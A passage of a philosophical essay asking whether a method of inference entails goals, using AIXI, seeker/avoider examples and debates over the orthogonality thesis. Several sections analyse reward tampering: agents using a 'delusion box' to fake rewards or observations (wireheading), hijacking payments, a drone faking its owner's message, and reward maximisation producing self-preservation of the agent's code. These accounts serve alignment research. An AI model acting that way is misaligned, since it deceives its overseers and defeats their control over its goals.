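The first is Bayesian inference, where the bias is in the prior. Sterkenburg adapts an example from John Norton about a chemist who finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form. The chemist already believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form, so she concludes that other samples of the salt will have the same form. She needs that belief to get from her data to her conclusion, and she includes it in her prior because she thinks it is true.

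If Hume was right, nothing ultimately justifies that belief. Johnson suggests in a note that people have to stop justifying their assumptions somewhere, and that the decision to stop must be practical. Sterkenburg answers that this assumes a theory of justification that requires designers to make such a decision. He also points out that if nothing can provide an ultimate justification, moral and political values can't either, since otherwise they would solve Hume's problem. This seems to be the strongest point in his reply. The castaway may have excellent moral reasons to want the white berries to be edible, perhaps because she has a child to feed, but those reasons don't support the prediction that the berries are edible.

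Johnson counts Bayes' rule itself among the canons. Sterkenburg replies that philosophers and mathematicians developed the arguments for it as a general account of rational learning, so an engineer can rely on them whatever society she works in. He accepts that those arguments are controversial and may involve commitments that aren't purely epistemic, such as a choice of how to measure accuracy. Practical considerations more clearly affect the choice of priors. Statisticians often use standard priors because ones that described their beliefs more faithfully would take too long to compute with.

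The second level is the theory of classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones. Under the basic rule, empirical risk minimisation, the designer specifies a class of possible classifiers and the program picks one that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. The castaway could use this rule too. If her class contains all eight rows of the table, two of them fit her edible red and blue berries perfectly but label the white ones differently. If it contains only "all edible" and "none edible", the rule selects "all edible", so her choice of class has settled the prediction about the white berries.

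Mathematicians have proved that, given enough examples, the rule will probably choose a classifier almost as accurate as the best one in the class. They assume that the examples come independently from one unchanging source and that the class isn't too complex. A simpler class gives a stronger guarantee, so a designer can have a reason to prefer simplicity without valuing it for its own sake. But the guarantee is of little use if every classifier in the class is inaccurate. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the guarantee as a justification relative to a model, and holds that no model has an absolute justification.

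Ravit Dotan's *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that choosing a theory requires non-epistemic values. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another unless people make assumptions about the problem. Other epistemic criteria, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to provide it.

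Sterkenburg thinks this overlooks the most obvious candidate, people's beliefs about the subject. A designer can choose a class of classifiers because she expects some of them to be accurate for the problem at hand. That expectation may be wrong, but accuracy is still her reason. He finds non-epistemic reasons elsewhere in the theory. Mathematicians assume that examples are independent partly because this makes proofs easier, although the assumption is implausible for some real problems.

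His third level is an actual program, a neural network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes them to reduce its errors. The researchers built some knowledge about shapes into the network's structure. A detector for a small feature, such as a stroke, that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts, so they made the network apply the same detectors everywhere. They also allowed for small shifts in position, which usually don't change which digit it is. This design reduced how many numbers the network had to learn, which is advisable under the theory of classification.

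These are beliefs about handwriting, and the researchers had epistemic reasons for building them in. Other choices were matters of convenience. The training method needs a measure of error that changes smoothly as the numbers in the network change, so the researchers used squared error instead of the more obvious measure, the number of digits the network gets wrong. They also had to choose the network's initial numbers, and had no epistemic reason to prefer one way of doing so. Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical considerations like these belong with the social and ethical values that concern Johnson. They probably don't settle her question, because a preference for faster calculations isn't a political commitment, even if it is a non-epistemic reason.

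Sterkenburg concedes that it may be impossible to isolate the learning algorithm from the rest of a project. He first treats the measure of error as part of stating the problem, which comes before the learning, but designers may also choose it to suit the training method, as with squared error. Social considerations could also influence this choice. A postal service might decide that sending a letter to the wrong city is worse than asking a clerk to read the envelope, and tell the engineers to penalise confident mistakes more heavily. This would give the engineers a reason to change how they measure error, but no new reason to doubt that a 7 shifted slightly to the right is still a 7.

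## How can one method of inference serve opposite goals?

A learner can use the Solomonoff prior to work out what to expect, but not what to do. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined the prior with decision theory to define AIXI, an ideal agent that takes actions and receives rewards. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its definition fits on one line, so it is easy to see which part deals with belief and which with goals.

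### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action, a_k. The environment responds with an observation, o_k, such as a camera image, and a reward, r_k, which is a number. Together these make up the agent's percept. A chess player might get a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

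a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that respond to the actions a_1 … a_m with the percepts o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m

"Arg max" picks the action that makes everything after it as large as possible.

W is the epistemic part. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment, because it computes what the agent will perceive after any series of actions. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), so shorter programs get more weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), also by Hutter, describes this sum as Solomonoff's prior with actions added. AIXI learns by dropping from the sum any program whose output doesn't match what the agent has perceived.

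Elimination gives the same answer as Bayes' rule in the two-box example, where one box holds a prize and the detector is right 80% of the time. Hutter treats a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic programs, so each program here already fixes whether the detector is right. Suppose the programs fall into four groups, with weights scaled to add up to 1.

| Prize | Detector points | Weight at first | Weight after the detector points left |
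|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| left | right | 0.1 | 0 |
| right | left | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| right | right | 0.4 | 0 |

The surviving programs have a total weight of 0.5, and those with the prize on the left have a weight of 0.4. The probability that the prize is in the left box is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, as before.

The square bracket contains the objective, which is the sum of the rewards from now until the agent's life ends at cycle m. Early and late rewards count equally. Making later rewards count for less would make the agent less patient without changing the weight of any program.

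The alternation of max and Σ joins the beliefs to the objective. AIXI can choose its actions but not its percepts, so it maximises over actions and averages over percepts, in the order in which they will occur. Suppose an agent may open only one box, and gets a reward of 1 if it finds the prize and 0 if it doesn't. It hasn't used the detector yet. If it opens a box immediately, its expected reward is 0.5. If it consults the detector first, the two readings are equally likely, and it can choose the better box after either one:

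0.5 × max(0.8, 0.2) + 0.5 × max(0.2, 0.8) = 0.8

The agent would get 0.5 again if it had to name a box before seeing the reading, and 1 if it could look inside both boxes before choosing. The alternation ensures that the agent's plan relies only on the information it will have when it acts.

### The seeker and the avoider

Suppose two agents, a seeker and an avoider, have the same detector but different employers. The seeker's employer pays 1 for finding the prize and nothing for an empty box. The avoider's employer pays 1 for an empty box and nothing for the prize. Each agent must open one box, and both know what their employers pay for.

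With only one action left, the rule simplifies to the expected utility calculation with rewards in place of utilities, the one-step version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*. The detector has pointed left, so both agents give the left box a probability of 0.8.

| Action | Seeker's expected reward | Avoider's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left box | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
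| Open the right box | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

The seeker opens the left box and the avoider opens the right one, though they agree about where the prize probably is. The detector is equally useful to both, since it raises each one's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8.

The opponent of the goal reading can turn this into an argument:

1. If a method of inference entails a goal, nobody can use the method correctly without having that goal.
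2. The seeker and the avoider both use the same method correctly.
3. Neither has the other's goal.
4. So the method entails neither goal.

The argument is valid, and its first premise only explains what "entails" means. To reject the second premise, a defender of the goal reading would have to find a mistake in one agent's reasoning, which looks difficult because the two columns differ only in where the 1s and 0s go.

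But the argument excludes only two goals. The method could still entail a third goal that both agents share, such as having accurate beliefs for their own sake, which would explain why both use the detector. Suppose using the detector reduces the expected value by 0.4. Using it is then worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 they can expect from opening a box without it. Neither agent would then use it, because they treat accuracy as a means to their other goals. In general, to show that a method doesn't entail a goal, an opponent needs one agent that uses the method correctly and lacks that goal, and may need a different agent for each goal.

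### When the reward is part of the evidence

The seeker and the avoider knew how their employers paid, but AIXI has to learn how it is rewarded. Rewards arrive as part of its percepts, so the programs it considers predict rewards as well as observations. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI starts out uncertain about both the environment and the reward function, and gives more weight to simpler versions of each.

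Suppose there are only two possible pay rules, "pay for the prize" and "pay for an empty box", and the first takes two bits fewer to write. Its weight is then four times as large, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. One copy of AIXI starts work for each employer. The detector points left for both, and each copy calculates:

Open the left box: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Open the right box: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

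Both copies open the left box, including the one whose employer pays for empty boxes, because AIXI's rule calculates an action from the history of percepts and actions, and their histories are identical so far. If the prize is there, one copy receives 1 and the other 0, which shows each copy how its employer pays. The employers hide the prizes again, and the detectors again point left. This time the first copy opens the left box and the second opens the right.

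The two copies therefore share the goal of maximising reward but have different beliefs about what brings it. They are like two taxi drivers who both want to earn as much as possible, but one has heard that the best fares are at the airport and the other that they are at the harbour. The drivers set off in opposite directions, but this doesn't show that their final goals differ.

AIXI is an awkward example of an agent whose beliefs can stay the same while its goal changes. Changing its reward signal changes the environment, and therefore the data it receives and the beliefs it forms, but its formal goal stays the same. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes the purpose of such an agent as maximising the expected sum of its future rewards, whatever it receives them for. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,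 acknowledge that standard AIXI represents only agents that maximise an external reward signal.

A person who judges goals by behaviour might still attribute different goals to the two copies. In a footnote to *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong informally suggests that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. One copy would keep finding prizes and the other empty boxes. But they might stop if they gained control of the payments. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that an agent whose only goal is reward may hijack its own reward function. Each copy could then pay itself 1 in every cycle and ignore the boxes, and Armstrong's test would not distinguish them.

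We get a cleaner example by taking the rewards out of the percepts and putting a utility function in the square bracket. The agent then perceives only observations, such as "prize" or "empty", and the utility function assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter define such agents for a wide class of utility functions, using the same kind of weighting over hypotheses as AIXI.

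Let the seeker's utility be 1 for a history that ends with "prize" and 0 for one that ends with "empty", and let the avoider's be the reverse. Neither has to learn how rewards are assigned, because neither receives any. After the detector points left, they have the same history and give every program the same weight, so they agree about what they would observe after each action. Yet from the first round, the seeker opens the left box and the avoider opens the right. No difference in their beliefs can explain this, so the second and third premises of the argument hold without the complication about rewards.

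However, these utility functions depend only on what the agents observe, so the seeker could get its 1 by hanging a photograph of a prize in front of its camera. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) lets utility also depend on the program q, so an agent can care about which environment it is really in. The utility then has to go inside the sum over programs, because it can differ between programs. The sum still includes the factor 2^(−ℓ(q)), which Mennen's agent uses in the same way whatever its utility function is.

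### From AIXI to the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a similar claim about intelligence as a whole. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, where "intelligence" means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

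Armstrong uses AIXI to defend a version of this thesis, which claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist. He argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI pursues whatever signal it receives at least as well as any other agent, up to a constant. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

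AIXI can't exist in the physical world, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent, with unlimited resources, that designs the best physically possible agent for achieving some goal G. Someone who denies that an intelligent agent with goal G could exist must say that even this designer would fail. They must then explain what would stop it, and for an ordinary goal like making paperclips, it is hard to think of anything. This doesn't prove that the designer would succeed.

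Armstrong also argues that if only certain goals were compatible with intelligence, oracles would be impossible. An oracle here is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers people's questions about the world. Anyone could ask it what would happen after each possible action and then choose the action that best served their own goal. The detector is a very small oracle, and the seeker and the avoider could both use it. Oracles would have to be impossible because connecting one to a less intelligent agent with a goal outside that set would produce an intelligent system with that goal.

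His argument assumes that the oracle would answer anyone truthfully. A machine with its own moral views might refuse to help a murderer, as a human expert might, but it would refuse because of those views, not because it couldn't predict what the murderer's plan would do.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a note that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be very difficult even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for agents people could build, but don't prove that it does. Neither author claims that all goals are equally likely.

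A single possible counterexample is enough for the argument against the goal reading, since it shows that a method doesn't entail a goal. It would not refute the weaker claim that good reasoners usually end up with similar goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which concerns intelligence as it actually developed, rejects an absolute separation between intelligence and values because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A bird that eats berries may learn to tell their colours apart and never learn anything about tides. This is a good reason to expect evolved reasoners to share certain values, but the bird could be right about a berry's colour whether it wanted to eat the berry or avoid it.

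An agent's environment can also pressure it to change its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, therefore distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in every environment, whereas the weak version requires only that almost every such combination be possible in at least one environment.

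*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives an example of such pressure. A powerful being threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip in reach unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser adopts the new goal because this leads to more paperclips. The example counts against the strong version but not the weak one, since the maximiser could have kept its goal if nobody had threatened it. It also shows a final goal changing while the method of inference stays the same.

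### The Humean root

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the orthogonality thesis with David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions. Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire.

If Hume was right, believing that a goal is good isn't enough to make an agent pursue it. This answers the objection that a very intelligent agent would come to believe that a certain goal was good and would pursue it for that reason alone.

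Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Or it might have nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, yet still pursue some final goal very effectively.

### Would a better reasoner give up a bad goal?

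Moral realists hold that some things are right or worth pursuing regardless of what anybody wants. Some of them expect a good enough reasoner to discover that making paperclips isn't worth a lifetime's effort, and to stop. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop a similar objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, though they don't explicitly endorse moral realism. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals, but doubt that it holds for general intelligence, which includes all the abilities people have. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones, and a more intelligent being should be able to do the same.

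Müller and Cannon imagine a machine that is superhumanly good at finding ways to win at the board game Go. Defenders of orthogonality expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things are more important than Go. They note that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions, so one can't answer this question about general intelligence by citing AIXI.

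Häggström replies that the machine could have all these thoughts, but would need a standard for judging whether a new goal was better than its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will use the standard it already has, which is how many paperclips each goal would lead to. By that standard, it should usually keep making paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so was never really a paperclip maximiser, and that its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the objection denies.

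The objection needs three claims, which Häggström calls moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any such agent that learns them will act on them.

He accepts that the paperclip maximiser would probably abandon its goal if all three claims are true. But he doubts that all three are true together, and philosophers dispute each one. Deutsch's view that people improve moral ideas through criticism, as they do scientific theories, would support the first two claims, but it wouldn't explain why an agent that had learned the moral truth must care about it.

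The reply to the objection works if any one of the three claims is false. Someone who denies that there are moral truths will reject the first, and a follower of Hume will reject the third. Bostrom suggests how moral realism and the orthogonality thesis could both be true. Perhaps anyone who fully understands the moral facts must act on them, but an agent can be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack an ability that full understanding requires.

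Bostrom supports this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. Suppose he can have an operation on Tuesday, with a pain of 10, or on Wednesday, with a pain of 1. He predicts both pains correctly, counts the Tuesday pain as 0 and chooses Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the operation hurts as much as he expected, and he minds it. Parfit thought the man's indifference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be very good at planning. The man could also use the same calendar, medical evidence and rules of probability as everyone else.

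A moral realist might object that this reply defines intelligence so that moral understanding doesn't count. If there are moral facts, someone who misses them has missed part of the truth, and a method of inference that leaves her unable to find them is a worse method. The realist could say that AIXI isn't a complete epistemology, as Popper's followers said of Bayesianism.

AIXI makes this position harder to hold. It could in principle learn to predict every argument that moral philosophers will make, since their books and lectures are observations like any others, and it would still maximise the same sum of rewards. If the realist accepts that AIXI would then know the moral truths, AIXI is a counterexample to the third claim. If she says that predicting the arguments isn't the same as knowing which are sound, she can keep the third claim, but she must then explain how AIXI could have learned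 which are sound, since better predictions alone wouldn't be enough.

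## Can any goal at all be attached to the same method?

The seeker and the avoider use the same method to pursue opposite goals, so the method entails neither goal. People who say AIXI can serve any goal are making a much stronger claim. Standard AIXI maximises only its reward signal, so they first have to replace that signal with something else.

The easiest replacement is a utility function over histories, which makes the claim trivially true in one sense. For any way of behaving, such as opening the left and right boxes in turn whatever the detector shows, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. An agent that maximises this utility will alternate between the boxes, whatever it believes. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, notes that this works for any behaviour and any prior, so without further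 restrictions such functions can't distinguish intelligent behaviour from unintelligent behaviour. The claim is more interesting, and harder to defend, for goals about the world, such as finding prizes or making paperclips.

### Agents that can edit their own evidence

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that choose actions by the same formula, modelled on AIXI's. The agents can share a prior, and they differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. One collects rewards, one tries to reach a goal quickly, one tries to predict its next observation, and one seeks knowledge. Each agent has a "delusion box", which stands for any means of altering observations before they reach the agent. As part of each action, the agent writes a program that the box applies to whatever the environment sends.

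The reward collector can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let p be its probability that it has a working box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because the collector can't get more than 1 in a world without a box. It will use the box once p exceeds 1 / (2 − r), which is 2/3 if r is 0.5, and it can raise p above that threshold by exploring.

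The goal-seeker's utility halves with every step it takes. Suppose it needs 10 steps to reach the goal honestly, but only three faked observations to make it look reached. Using the box then has a utility of at least p × 2^(−3), while honest work has a utility of 2^(−10), so the agent cheats even if p is only slightly above 1/128. The predictor programs the box to show something monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeker avoids using the box constantly, since it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for most of this informally rather than proving it.

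The reward collector doesn't have to believe anything false. It can know that the 1s come from the box and still prefer them, because its utility function counts 1s from any source. Researchers call this wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat so they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

A utility function over histories helps a little, because histories include actions, so a designer can penalise tampering. But *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* argues that the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties.

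Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a simpleton that always gets a reward of 0, and the agent can use the box while still observing the world. The reward collector then gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its code survives. Its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, although nobody gave it that goal.

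### Goals about a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film on television changes what he sees but not his opinion of how the dogs are.

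Suppose the seeker may keep one box, and its detector has pointed left. It can look into a box first, with a penalty of 0.1, or hang a photograph of a prize in front of its camera, with no penalty.

| Action | Utility depends on what the seeker sees | Utility depends on its model |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then keep the box with the prize | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hang the photograph and keep the left box | 1 | 0.8 |

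In the second column, the photograph guarantees that the seeker sees a prize. In the third, the model includes the fact that the seeker hung the photograph, so seeing a prize is no evidence about the box. The left box still has a probability of 0.8, and the seeker does better to look.

This works only if the model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. His goal was harmless, but he failed to achieve it because he had a false belief about the object.

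A goal about the state of the world can also lead an agent to delude itself, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a utility function over states that is highest when the agent's delusion fixes its reward at 1. An agent with this utility function and an accurate model would delude itself on purpose.

Daniel Dewey took another approach in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, his agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it from experience. The agent judges each possible future by the distribution it would have if that future came about. Suppose a drone delivering a sandwich assigns a probability of 0.6 to its owner wanting it at home and 0.4 to her wanting it at work. Flying straight to her home is worth 0.6. Phoning her first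 is worth 0.9, because the drone would learn where she wants the sandwich, with 0.1 deducted for the call.

Now suppose the drone can fake a message from its owner that reads "home". If its rules treat every message as reliable, faking one is worth 1 and the drone will do it. If the rules account for who wrote the message, the probability stays at 0.6 and phoning is better. A designer therefore has to supply rules that link evidence to utility functions, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which messages should count as evidence of what the owner wants.

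### Looking for diamonds in a program

Hibbard admits that his method won't work in every environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't define a utility function in terms of a model the agent hasn't learned yet. She can only describe the things she cares about and hope the agent finds something in its model that matches.

The problem is severe for AIXI because its hypotheses can be any programs. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* discusses AIXI-tl, a version that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. AIXI-tl can maximize direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward, but would be hard to adapt to the goal of making diamonds.

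The goal of making diamonds is hard to attach to AIXI-tl, even though the amount of diamond is easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification* explains that AIXI-tl uses only the output of each program, which predicts what the agent's camera will show. A program may contain a detailed model of the world's atoms, but there is no general rule for finding the model or reading it. A program might even make its predictions by simulating an alien civilisation that works them out, and the utility function would then have to decode the aliens' thoughts to count diamonds. If the designer settles for pictures of diamonds as the goal, the agent can simply arrange for its camera to show them.

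The earlier proposal to let utility depend on the program itself is mathematically sound, but specifying the right utility function is much harder than including one in an equation. For the function to measure diamonds, the designer would need to know how to find diamonds in every program on AIXI's list.

A designer might instead limit the hypotheses to ones she can read. *Ontology identification* describes an agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. The designer can then write a rule that measures diamond by counting the right kind of carbon atoms. But the real universe is not made of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer,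 and nobody knows what that would lead it to do here. The designer made the goal expressible by changing what the agent could believe, so she has not attached a new goal to the same method.

*Ontology identification* also suggests a less drastic limit, in which hypotheses must describe causes and effects in a form people can inspect. The designer could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This might still fail if the best hypothesis in that form is a simulation of some other program.

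None of this refutes the orthogonality thesis, which, as Arbital points out, doesn't require every design to suit every goal. The thesis also excludes a few goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no agent can do however it forms its beliefs.

### When a better theory leaves the goal undefined

Even a goal that fits an agent's present beliefs may not fit its later ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the list of things and states in an agent's model. Standard AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers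 only to percepts, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate the new model's states into states of the old one and use the old utilities. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that makes the two models match as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state, predicts the result of an action in the other model and translates back, the result should be close to what it would have predicted directly. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent will see.

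He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation his program found was as follows:

| New position | Corresponding old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each |
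| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. But suppose its goal had been to stand in old position 2. The same translation gives new position 2 a utility of 1 and new position 3 a utility of about 0.5. Someone who wanted to stand one step from the left end would think position 3 was worth nothing, while someone who wanted to be a third of the way along might find both positions acceptable. Before the discovery, both goals had the same description in the four-position model.

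De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. Even a better algorithm would face the harder problem that the new theory may separate things the old goal treated as one. A diamond maker that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this to people asking how much they should care about chimpanzees, once they know that chimpanzee minds have some of the same parts as human minds. Physics and biology can describe these cases in full detail without settling either question. So better inference can force an agent to revise its goal, but it doesn't determine how the agent should revise it.

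### Rewards that the agent never perceives

Kosoy tries to avoid this problem by defining goals in a way that applies to every model. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to a charity to save someone's life in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but someone could check it. Kosoy therefore considers rewards that an agent doesn't perceive but can estimate with an experiment, even if the experiment is expensive or disturbs what it measures.

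Kosoy defines the state of the environment as the probabilities of everything the agent might observe after any series of actions. If two situations give the same probabilities, no experiment could tell them apart, so they count as one state and must have the same reward. She proves that for every reward function on these states that meets certain mathematical conditions, the agent can do an experiment whose result equals the reward on average.

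She excludes goals that depend on differences nobody could detect. Suppose an agent can press a red or a green button, and one of them pleases a ghost that has no effect on anything, so the agent can't learn which. An expected utility maximiser could still have the goal of pleasing the ghost. If it started with a probability of 0.6 for the red button, it would press red forever, and the probability would still be 0.6 after a billion presses. The goal fits the formula for choosing actions, but learning can't help the agent achieve it.

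Her definition also excludes some goals that people have. A bodyguard may step in front of a bullet because he cares about what happens to someone else after he is dead. If an agent receives only one special "dead" observation after it dies, every death looks the same to it and must have the same reward. It then can't prefer a death that saves somebody to one that doesn't. Kosoy considers several repairs, including one that allows undetectable rewards again but gives up the guarantee that the agent can learn.

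### Hypotheses that stop predicting

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter asked which utility functions AIXI can have if they don't need to be sums of rewards. They showed that an agent has an optimal policy, meaning a best rule for choosing actions, if its utility function is continuous. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired precision.

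Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so it would always do better to wait one more step. But an agent that waits forever gets 0. The agent can have this goal, but it can't use the rule "take the best action" to decide when to press.

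A more surprising difficulty comes from AIXI's beliefs. Some of its programs eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. A hypothesis might give one observation a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Standard AIXI sums only the rewards its hypotheses predict, so the missing 0.2 contributes nothing. If AIXI instead uses a utility function over whole histories, someone has to decide what value to give a history that breaks off.

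On one reading, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, and the designer must assign a utility to unfinished histories. On another, it represents ignorance about what comes next, and Wyeth and Hutter show how to calculate expected utility in this case by assuming the worst possible continuation. Solomonoff's approach, a third option, is to ignore hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

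In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, an agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky one for a reward of 2 at each step. Each risky action removes half of the remaining probability before its reward arrives, so the first risky reward counts for 1/2 of its value, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on.

Always safe: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

Always risky, if missing probability is death: 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

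Always risky, after scaling up: 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

Wyeth and Hutter value the safe policy at 1 and the risky policy at 2/3 for an agent that treats missing probability as death, so that agent should play safe. Their rewards also imply that the risky policy is worth 2 to an agent that scales the missing probability away, so that agent should take the risk. If the agent instead assumes the worst, the result depends on which rewards are possible. When the only rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the risky policy is worth only 2/3.

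On the death reading, the zero point of the rewards also matters. If we subtract 3 from each reward, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1, while death still brings no further reward. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent should risk death. In expected utility theory, adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change which choice is best, but here the subtraction applies only to steps the agent survives.

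How the agent reads missing probability affects what a program can compute. Wyeth and Hutter show that if a program can approximate the utility function from below, and the agent assumes the worst about missing probability, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Its estimates rise towards the right answer, though nobody can tell how close they are. This result generally fails when missing probability is read as death and rewards are negative.

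The two agents in the perilous environment have the same rewards and the same hypotheses with the same weights, but they act differently. This makes the boundary between beliefs and goals less clear than AIXI's formula suggests. The death reading looks like a factual claim, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it is generally true. Assuming the worst is more like an attitude to risk, and they say that ignorance alone doesn't justify it. But neither reading favours finding prizes over avoiding them, so an opponent of the goal reading can accept all of this. She should claim only that the same method can serve many goals, including opposite ones, and admit that for some goals she must first decide what the agent's beliefs mean.

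## Can a prior do the work of a goal, and can a goal shape belief?

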